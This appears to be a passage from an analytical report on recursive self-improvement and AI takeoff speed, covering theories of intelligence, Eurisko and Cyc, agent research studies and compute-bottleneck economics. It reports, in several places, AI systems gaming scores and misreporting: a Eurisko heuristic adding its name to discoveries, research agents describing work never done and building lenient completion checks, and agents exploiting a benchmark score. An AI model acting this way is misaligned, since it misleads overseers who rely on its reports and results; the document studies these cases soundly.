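Other comparisons gave mixed results. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that revise their own methods of improvement. One of them, MetaRSI-v1, gained 7.2 points in its next round with its revised method and 4.9 points without it. After five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7, and the later rounds added less in both cases. Another system, AIDE², scored almost the same with its new research agent (0.780) as with its original one (0.782), from three runs each. A self-improving system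 can therefore become somewhat better at making improvements, but the evidence so far is for modest gains under fixed conditions.

### Whether modern AI has a theory to find

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that intelligence is probably understandable in principle. They give four reasons in *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

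People have often declared something beyond science and been wrong. Lord Kelvin, for example, still believed in a "vital principle" of life in 1903. Such mistakes are a good reason to expect that people will eventually understand intelligence, but they don't show that the theory will be short or arrive in time to affect a takeoff.

Intelligence also has a visible regularity, in that the same kind of brain that made stone handaxes went on to design nuclear reactors without evolving a special region for nuclear engineering. This is the strongest of the four reasons, and it counts against an extreme version of the Swiss army knife view. But a system can have broad abilities without a simple inner structure. A language model writes poems and computer code with the same network, and nobody can briefly describe what its parameters do.

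Their third reason is that there must be a level of explanation between single neurons and everyday psychology. Some people with amnesia repeatedly tell the same joke in the same words, so a stable process must be producing it, and researchers could in principle trace it. The fourth is that researchers have already explained parts of intelligence, such as how to weigh a simple hypothesis against one that fits the data better. They also fully understood Deep Blue, because people had written its code by hand.

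Chess also provides a counterexample. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network for evaluating positions in 2020. They later removed their handwritten evaluation rules because the network worked better, even though people understood the rules completely and the network only in part.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that large language models may have no short and complete description, since the machinery behind one behaviour could be scattered across a thousand places. In *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, they cite small successes. Researchers have worked out how a small network does addition, and why some models ranked 9.11 above 9.9 (they were treating the numbers as dates). Researchers still cannot explain anything much more complex.

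Separating a trained model from the method that produces it narrows the disagreement. A frontier model may have trillions of parameters, but the method can be short. nanoGPT, a teaching version of GPT-2, defines the network and its training in about 600 lines of code. AI researchers mostly work on the method, so they need some way to predict how changing it will affect the model, not a theory of every parameter. Existing theory allows such predictions for only a few things, such as learning rates and the balance between model size and data.

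If a much more complete theory of intelligence exists, a system smarter than its designers could gain a great deal at once by finding it. The system might derive a better learning method from the theory, confirm it with a few tests and run it on existing chips. AI systems have already proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so they may be well suited to finding such a theory. But the advantage depends on people having left most of the theory undiscovered, because a theory simple enough for people to complete would already be in use by the time such a system arrived.

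Even if no such theory exists, a smarter system could still run many trials in parallel, choose them more carefully and learn more from each failure, as the Mendel machine does on a small scale through its comparisons. Its progress could be fast, but it would consist of many separate gains, each of which would need testing.

The evidence so far best fits the case in which theories are only partial. Yang's rules and the Chinchilla formula let researchers replace many large experiments with smaller ones, though neither is a method for designing networks. A smarter system could speed up AI research considerably by extending theories of this kind, especially if it could predict from small models which ideas would work in large ones.

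## What a system must know to improve itself

Existing theories of intelligence are incomplete, so a system trying to improve itself also needs other knowledge. It may need facts about the world, the methods of AI research, and research judgement, which is skill at choosing problems and experiments worth pursuing. It may also need to understand its own workings. How much of each it needs affects how fast it can improve.

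| Kind of knowledge | If the system needs a lot | If it needs little |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | It has to gather them first, however good its design | A better design can quickly put it far ahead |
| Methods of AI research | It has to learn by practice in a working laboratory | It can start from published papers and code |
| Research judgement | People go on choosing the directions, and their pace limits the loop | It can make up for poor choices by trying many ideas |
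| Its own workings | It has to wait until somebody can explain what its parameters do | It can train a successor without understanding either of them |

### Content or design

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson argued that a mind's ability depends mostly on its content, a large stock of facts, habits and small tricks that builds up piece by piece. Yudkowsky thought design mattered more, because a well-designed mind would soon acquire the content it needed.

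If Hanson was right, a project with a brilliant new design would still have to spend years gathering content or get it from others, and its rivals could keep up. Yudkowsky's view implies that one insight about design could put a single system far ahead of everyone else.

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had already tested this question in 1976 with AM, a program that started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for inventing new concepts and judging how interesting they were. AM rediscovered prime numbers and the conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but then it largely stopped making discoveries. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which suited the sets AM had started with better than the number theory it had reached, and which AM could not change.

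His next program, Eurisko, could change its own heuristics. It stored them in the same form as its other concepts, so it could use them to create and revise one another. In 1981 Eurisko designed a fleet that won a national championship in a space-war game, and it won again the next year under new rules. Lenat had guided it closely, though, and gave himself 60% of the credit. Some of its apparent self-improvement was also not real. One heuristic earned almost the highest possible rating by finding valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers.

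Eurisko also stopped making gains. Lenat and John Seely Brown offered an explanation in 1983. AM represented each concept as a short program in Lisp, a language well suited to mathematics, so a small random change often produced another meaningful concept. As the concepts became more advanced, the programs got longer, and most changes produced nonsense. Much of AM's apparent creativity came from knowledge people had built into the language.

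Lenat concluded that programs learned slowly because they knew so little. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand until the system knew enough to learn by reading. In 1986 he expected this to take about 250,000 rules. Cyc eventually held tens of millions of statements but still could not take over the work of adding to its knowledge.

In 2008, Hanson thought Lenat had drawn the right lesson from Eurisko. Yudkowsky doubted that Cyc's entries were knowledge at all. A program can store "cats have fur" as a link between two labels and still be unable to recognise a cat.

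### What language models did to the dispute

Cyc's failure could mean that content mattered less than Hanson believed, or that writing it by hand was a bad way to supply it. Language models are evidence for the second explanation. An untrained network of the same design can do nothing useful, and in Patel and Han's experiments, newer data improved training more than newer recipes did. Hanson was right that a capable system needs an enormous amount of content.

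Yudkowsky was right that a general design can acquire the knowledge it needs. A short training program extracts the facts from ordinary text in a few months, so nobody enters them one at a time. The design still has to be good enough, since earlier networks trained on text learned much less from it.

In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson, because it had surpassed every human player without studying any human games. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, while general ability requires many. Go also has fixed rules, so a program can generate all its own practice. A system can't learn the history of medicine or the habits of a particular company that way.

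Facts therefore affect the speed of takeoff less than either man expected, because every leading developer already trains on most of the written record. Hanson's argument still applies to knowledge missing from that record, such as the professional skills that developers have to pay experts to write examples of.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Eurisko was one of many programs that improved themselves for a while and then stalled. Some researchers concluded that no machine could keep improving itself without limit, and called the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy". *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) sets out the case for and against their view.

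Three arguments support it. Animals learn, but every species has a ceiling, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. AI programs had either learned within a predefined area or been general only because people programmed them to be. Every learner also needs some bias, meaning built-in assumptions about what is likely. A strong bias allows fast learning in a narrow area, and a weak one makes learning too slow to be useful.

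Hall answered partly by pointing to evolution. It also works by search, so it should have stalled at single-celled life, much as AM stalled. It didn't, so some technique must keep the search manageable as complexity grows. He found the example of science more convincing. A single researcher has limited time and memory and may hold on to a wrong assumption for life, but a scientific community contains people with many different biases, and sooner or later one of them fits the problem. If engineers can build one machine as capable as a researcher, they can build a community of them.

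He therefore thought unlimited self-improvement was possible, but only for a community of AIs as capable as research scientists. An AI of average human ability would not be enough, so he expected a slower takeoff than Bostrom had feared. He put the required level at an IQ of about 140, though little evidence supports that figure.

He was wrong about the order of events. He expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI, but language models became good programmers early. A community is also much easier to assemble than he supposed, since a developer who has trained one model can run thousands of copies. It is less clear whether copies of one model differ enough to correct one another's biases.

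### Skill that nobody has written down

A community of AI researchers needs to know how AI research is done. Epoch AI has divided the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks to rate how far AI automates each one. Papers and public code explain many of these tasks, but written instructions are not always enough. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. No laboratory succeeded from published descriptions alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

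AI companies also keep some of their methods secret. Anthropic gave outside evaluators extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A system that works inside such a company can read its code, records and internal discussions, so it has less to work out for itself than a system elsewhere.

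The remaining skill exists only in people's heads. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on how people acquire such skill. Experts mostly recognise situations instead of weighing every option. A firefighter who sees a typical garage fire knows at once what to watch for and what to do. In an unfamiliar case, the firefighter imagines how a plan would play out, using experience to judge which details matter.

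The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about whether to trust expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it develops only when the domain is regular enough to learn and the expert has long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Weather forecasters meet both conditions because they repeat the same task daily and soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts face a new problem each time and may never learn the answer. A 1992 review by James Shanteau listed forecasters, chess masters and physicists among the professions whose experts perform well, and analysts, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among those whose experts do not.

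Practice also helps more in predictable activities. In 2014, Brooke Macnamara and colleagues combined many studies and found that differences in practice explained 24% of the variation in performance at highly predictable activities, but only 4% at unpredictable ones.

Some AI research meets these conditions. A programmer trying to make training code faster learns within minutes whether a change worked, and a small training run gives a clear score within hours. Developers choosing methods for the next frontier model get much poorer feedback. A frontier training run takes months, and they change many things at once, so they often can't tell which change helped. Kaplan's rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data misled the field for two years, even though researchers could measure every result precisely.

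AI should learn the first kind of skill most easily, and the evidence fits. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up the code that trains a small model, using the same task each time. It reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These gains depend on how slow the original code was, so they don't mean that training in general has sped up as much.

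Where feedback is poor, people may have less skill for AI to match. AI can also get more out of scarce feedback, because a model could study all the records its company has kept of its training runs, while a researcher may take part in only a handful of frontier runs in a career. How many more runs the model would need is a question about experiments and computing power.

### Carrying out research without supervision

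Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested whether agents can carry out research after someone else has chosen the direction. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also specified the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. Nine agents each wrote all 15 papers, and none of the 135 papers met every condition.

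Of these papers, 114 failed the integrity checks, usually because the paper did not match its code, reported numbers that contradicted the records, or described work the agent had never done. Lee and colleagues examined 64 of the runs and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completion check from the same faulty schedule, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete although four were missing.

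A paper failed if it missed a single item, and 128 papers lacked a required file or record. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, met 98% of the integrity items and 84% of the items on the research itself. It was also the judge, so its own marks may be too high. Newer models did much better than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 4.8 met 60% of the research items, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 80%. Agents therefore seem to be learning research methods quickly, but they could not yet be trusted to finish a project without someone checking it.

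### How much judgement matters

Anthropic describes setting the direction as a single-digit percentage of research work. If people keep a share s of the work and AI does the rest k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k)

If 5% of research time goes to work that needs human judgement, and AI does the rest 50 times as fast, research as a whole goes more than 14 times as fast. If the human share is 25%, research goes less than 4 times as fast, however fast the AI is. A small need for human judgement therefore still allows a large acceleration, but it keeps the loop from running at the speed of the AI.

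Anthropic tried to measure Claude's judgement using real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a step that led the work off course. Claude models saw the record up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

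These figures don't show that the model had better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researchers went wrong. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that a share f of ordinary decisions resemble the first group and the rest resemble the second. If both percentages hold for the same model, it would choose better than the researcher in this share of cases:

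0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

This is more than half only if f is above 68%, so the model would be the better guide only if researchers got over two thirds of their decisions wrong.

The grading adds further uncertainty because a Claude judge may prefer suggestions that resemble its own, although the 20% result suggests that it doesn't always. The judge also had to guess where the models' suggestions would have led, since nobody carried them out. The improvement from 51% to 64% amounts to about 17 moments, and chance alone could move each percentage by about eight points. Claude's judgement probably improved over those months, but the test can't measure how fast.

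### Many ideas in place of good ones

A system with poor judgement might succeed by trying enough ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on whether a weak AI model can train a stronger one. The score is the share of a performance gap that the method closes:

share closed = (result − weak teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the best possible score was 80%, a result of 70% would close half the gap.

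Two researchers spent seven days refining four published methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, 800 hours in total, and closed 97%. They devised and ran their own experiments, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison favoured the agents, which had far more working hours and could build on earlier results. People had also chosen the problem because it had a single objective score. Some agents exploited that score. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and instructed the strong model to choose it without using the teacher. Anthropic disqualified such entries.

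The best method also closed 94% of the gap on new maths tasks and 47% on coding tasks, but the second-best method lowered coding performance. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents had partly found tricks that suited the small models in the experiment.

A later study had more success at large scale. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 repair faults such as deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its safety training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the safety tests, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So the failure on Sonnet 4 was not a general limit. The study also reported that Sonnet 5 outscored 28 human safety researchers, but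 the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their proposals.

Anthropic suggests that a large number of ideas may make up for a lack of research judgement. This works when every idea can be scored reliably and with few resources. In its technical account of the first experiment, Anthropic acknowledges that the main difficulty then becomes designing tests on which agents can improve their scores without exploiting the tests' details. Designing them still requires judgement about what to measure.

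Adding agents also helps less when their ideas are alike. In the first experiment, each agent began with a different vague hint, such as a suggestion to reweight the data. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. In the later study, 98% of the proposals used the same published technique to fix sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. This is a problem for Hall's community of AI scientists, because copies of the same model tend to share a bias. But it may be easy to reduce, since a few vague hints made a large difference.

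### Problems without a score

Many research questions have no score to raise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

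The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of GPU experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents then abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half their model budget.

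The agents' own review tool never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over. If AI can recognise poor research more reliably than it can avoid producing it, developers could use its reviews to train AI to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the tool would have recognised a good one.

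Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. A second run of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same faults, so the first model and its software probably did not fully explain them.

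The studies are compatible because agents did very well when a score could stand in for judgement, and poorly when they had to decide for themselves whether an approach was worth pursuing. How much this slows takeoff depends on how much of AI research has a usable score, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own estimate, but leading a task with a clear target requires much less judgement than choosing the target.

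### Whether a system must understand itself

People can become better thinkers without knowing how neurons store a memory. A machine might also improve itself without understanding its own parameters, or it might need to understand them first.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues that complete and lasting self-improvement probably requires introspection, defined as a system's ability to simulate and evaluate its own operation. The paper starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that machines usually build things simpler than themselves, while living things can produce offspring as complex as they are or more so. Von Neumann proposed that a machine above some critical level of complexity could do this too. It would need a working mechanism and a full description of itself to copy.

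Software can meet this requirement, because a theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 implies that a program can obtain its own complete code and compute with it. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that runs its own code in a simulated computer and can change any part of itself. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. Even a system that knew itself perfectly would therefore need to test its changes, or prove that they were improvements when it could find a proof.

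Current language models' knowledge of themselves is far from perfect. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it instead described the standard method of carrying the one. Later that year Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted patterns representing particular concepts into several models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed anything. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call such partial abilities "quasi-introspection".

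They link this weakness to why self-improvement loops tend to stall. Models that criticise and rewrite their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they may make their answers worse. But the cause could simply be a lack of feedback. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors kept improving for many rounds using test scores, although none of them understood the language model they were built on.

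What a system must know to improve itself also depends on what counts as the system. If it is only a language model, a full description has to cover the model's parameters. If it also includes the training code and data, an AI can change those and train a successor without interpreting any parameters, as human developers already do.

Models can direct changes to their own parameters without inspecting them. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a language model read a passage, write notes on what followed from it and train on those notes. They rewarded the model for notes that later helped it answer questions without the passage. Its accuracy reached 47.0%, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone and 46.3% when it trained on notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. However, the model began to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

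Training on a model's own output carries another risk, which researchers call model collapse. If each generation learns only from text that the last one wrote, rare material disappears and quality declines. Zhang and colleagues point out that this could happen even to a system that understood itself perfectly. But collapse is avoidable. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse when developers kept the original data and added the new text to it. Systems can also discard output that fails a test, as they do with computer code.

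A system can therefore begin to improve itself while knowing almost nothing about its own parameters, but this ignorance slows it down. A system that understood its parameters could perhaps repair a fault or add a skill directly, without months of training. People can so far make only narrow changes of this kind. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues edited one layer of a GPT model so that it generated text placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If an AI learned to edit whole skills as precisely, it could skip some training runs and shorten the generation time, which would speed up a takeoff that had already begun.

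## How far experiments and computing power limit what can be learned

A system that can't interpret its own parameters has to train a successor to find out whether a change helps. More reasoning can't always replace that training run, because no existing theory predicts how well a new architecture will perform after months of training at full scale.

### Small experiments and full-scale ones

Experiments already use most of the computing power that AI companies put into research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to training that did not directly produce a released model.

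Researchers can test some changes with little computing power. With faster code, for example, they only have to check that it gives the same results in less time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work like this, such as making trained models cheaper to run, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of computing power to test. But gains from the easily tested changes may also run out sooner. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, better code can at most double that speed.

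Other changes, like the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, show their full value only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale. At those rates, five years of progress would look like an 8-fold gain in small experiments and a 98-fold gain at the frontier. Outsiders know less about reinforcement learning, because companies have published little on how its results change with scale.

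Full-scale experiments are also slow. A frontier training run takes about three months, so at most four can run in sequence each year. A run a thousandth of that size would take about two hours on the same chips, if the chips could share the work perfectly. Evaluation can be slow too. Measuring how well a model predicts text is quick, but testing an agent on a long project takes as long as the agent needs to finish it, which was up to six days per question in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

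In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ho and Whitfill imagine an unlimited number of researchers as good as Alec Radford. Even these researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

### Thinking in place of computing

How much this slows a takeoff depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ (sigma). Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If companies then use 2% more computing per researcher to do the same amount of research, σ is 2. If they hardly change the mix, because every researcher needs a fixed number of experiments, σ is close to 0. Tadepalli's σ instead measured substitution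 between work on different research tasks.

The standard formula keeps the elasticity constant:

research input = [a C^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

C is the computing available for experiments, L is the number of researchers, human or AI, and a is the weight on computing. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, C^a L^(1−a).

Let C and L both start at 1, with equal weights. Then multiply the researchers by 1,000 and leave computing alone.

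With σ = 1: 1,000^½ ≈ 32

With σ = ½: 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/1,000) ≈ 1.998

In the second calculation, an unlimited number of researchers would only remove the small term in the brackets, so research input cannot exceed 1 ÷ ½, or 2. With equal weights, the limit for any elasticity σ below 1 is 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Elasticity (σ) | Research input with 1,000 times the researchers | Ceiling with unlimited researchers |
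|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none |
| 2 | 266 times | none |

Because some work is duplicated, the rate of progress rises by a smaller factor than research input. If λ, the exponent on research input, is 0.6, a 32-fold rise in input makes progress only about 8 times as fast.

AI systems that do research also need chips, which then can't be used for experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but if growth continued at this rate, a company would soon have to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments.

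### The case that computing stops the acceleration

In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett objected that a compute bottleneck could prevent a software-only acceleration, in which AI improves its own software while the supply of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but if σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, is below 1, their research input approaches a ceiling. Because improvements also keep getting harder to find, progress would eventually slow.

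Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out that with σ below 1, the acceleration could continue only if each proportional improvement were easier to find than the last. A fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but the loop is weaker. Acceleration sustains itself only if the returns to research, r, multiplied by the weight on thinking, exceed 1. Davidson and Houlden set that weight at one half. Ho and Whitfill derived one third from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries. Computing's share of that total is 59%, or about 75% after adjustments for factors such as equity and non-research staff. They chose a figure in the middle, about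 two thirds, which leaves one third for thinking. At that weight r must exceed 3, and none of their central estimates did. A thousandfold increase in researchers would still raise research input tenfold, so progress could jump before it slowed.

Some forecasts assume, without testing it, that computing power limits progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat computing power for experiments as the only input to better algorithms. Under that assumption, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and a software-only acceleration is impossible. This may be a reasonable way to extend trends from a period when computing power and staff grew together, but it doesn't show what would happen if research labor became abundant while computing power remained scarce.

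### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from AI companies' choices. They gathered data on staff, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. They estimated how much more computing power per employee the companies used when wages rose relative to the price of computing power.

The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which would make thinking and computing good substitutes. But useful experiments may need more computing as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing raw computing with frontier-sized experiments, measured as each company's research computing divided by the computing it used for training. This time the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable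 from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Computing became much cheaper while wages made up a shrinking share of the companies' research spending, so the companies seem to have replaced labour with computing. But frontier training runs grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, the companies spent a growing share of their money on the input whose price was rising faster, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

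Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Both results would be distorted if the true ratio changed over the years, though not if it was constant and merely different from a third. The assumption also makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company and year, although the second analysis is supposed to measure how companies varied that number.

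The higher estimate also depends on method. It fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing. An elasticity slightly below 1 would eventually stop an acceleration, but perhaps only after a very large rise in ability. With equal weights on researchers and computing, and computing held fixed, an elasticity of 0.89 still lets a thousandfold increase in researchers raise research input about 16-fold, and adding more researchers could raise it up to about 300-fold.

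### What researchers expect

In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers guessed that abundant AI labour might make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed how uncertain they were. They expected the time needed to run experiments to remain a constraint. If their guesses are treated as upper limits on the speed-up, with equal weights and no duplicated work, they correspond to elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and about 0.8.

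The need for computing power varies with the kind of research. In a survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the researchers who used the most computing power were the most worried that a lack of it would limit their contributions.

Forecasters have taken this constraint more seriously over time. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) predicted superintelligence about a year after the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer, with no increase in training computing. Their later *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) counts experiments as well as labour as an input to progress. This change alone delayed their forecast for the superhuman coder by about a year.

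The forecasters polled AI researchers to judge how strongly progress depends on experiments. A natural question to ask them is how much slower research would go with a tenth of the computing power. With equal weights, the formula gives a slowdown of 5.5 times if σ is 0.5, 3.2 times if σ is 1, and 2.3 times if σ is 2.

The formula assumes that ten times as much of both researchers and computing produces ten times as much research. So if a tenth of the computing makes research s times slower, ten times the researchers with the original amount of computing should make it 10/s times as fast. An estimate of 5.5 times slower therefore implies that the extra researchers would speed research up only 1.8 times, while an estimate of 2.3 times slower implies a speed-up of 4.3 times.

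Such answers are easy to get wrong. A team used to plentiful computing power would work badly in the first weeks after losing most of it, and better once it had learned to use less. People may answer with those first weeks in mind, but the forecast needs the figure for a team that has adapted.

### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson doubts that limited computing power would stop the acceleration, partly because researchers could run smaller experiments. If results at a thousandth of frontier scale reliably held at full scale, the computing power for one frontier run would be enough for 1,000 experiments. By Whitfill and Wu's reasoning, though, a fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't change whether the acceleration can continue. AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, which the Transformer's history suggests is difficult.

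Davidson also argues that better researchers would choose better experiments. Researchers interviewed by Forethought gave examples, such as removing subtle bugs before a run starts and stopping a run early once they have the answer. With vast amounts of labour, companies could also move towards research that needs less computing, such as improving the software around a model.

The *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* treats better research judgement as the main way to make progress despite limited computing power. Faster coding helps less and less as experiments become the constraint, whereas better judgement makes every experiment more valuable. The model therefore tests whether improving judgement alone could sustain an acceleration without extra chips. With median settings it could not, because each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research takes 20% longer than the last.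 In 38% of the simulations, however, successive doublings get faster. These results depend on how quickly AI's judgement improves, which the forecasters inferred from how quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures.

Davidson's remaining argument is that low elasticities imply implausible ceilings. Tadepalli notes that models of AI-driven growth typically use elasticities of 0.5 to 0.67 between tasks, based on estimates for labour and capital across the whole economy. If those figures applied to thinking and experiments, with equal weights on each, the ceiling would be two to four times the current rate of progress. A million AI researchers, each better than any living person, would then produce at most four times as much AI progress as today's staff.

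This is a good reason not to borrow elasticities from factories and offices, but a weaker reason to reject ceilings altogether. A ceiling of 20 or 100 is much easier to believe and would still leave room for a very fast takeoff. The formula may also fail at such extremes. Nobody has observed a thousandfold increase in researchers with computing held constant, and economists designed these equations for inputs that grow by a few percent a year.

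### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and historical data, and that controlled experiments would now teach more. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. They also want to test methods at several scales to see how often gains in small training runs carry over to large ones. Other experiments would separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. But a test at frontier scale costs as much as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it.

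Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the earlier estimates of σ inconclusive and were still asking for such experiments in September 2026. In their ideal design, AI companies would randomly assign both staff and computing to their research teams. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice both.

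It would be hard to tell the competing views apart with the survey. With equal weights, doubling the researchers multiplies research input by 1.33 if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, by 1.41 if it is 1 and by 1.46 if it is 2. Managers can't estimate progress that precisely. With 1,000 times as many researchers, the multipliers are 2, 32 and 266, so a useful experiment needs a very large change in labour. Companies can't hire people on that scale for a trial, but they could give one team 1,000 times as many AI agents as another and give both the same computing power for experiments. The result would still depend on how good the agents were, so it could change with each new model.

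### Waiting for the physical world

More chips would relieve the shortage, but an advanced chip takes hundreds of manufacturing steps over several months, and a new chip factory takes years to build. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, accounts for these delays by adding costs to any expansion of computing or other capital.

More or faster AI researchers can shorten the time spent thinking, but they do much less to shorten manufacturing. Suppose a new chip takes 100 days of design followed by 200 days of production and physical tests. Designers who think 1,000 times as fast reduce the total from 300 days to just over 200. Making them another ten times faster saves about two more hours. To shorten the total much further, they would have to change the production process or find a quicker test that gives the same information.

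An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person would have the equivalent of seven and a half years to think during a three-month training run. It could prepare a next experiment for every likely result, but it would still have to wait to learn which result the run produced.

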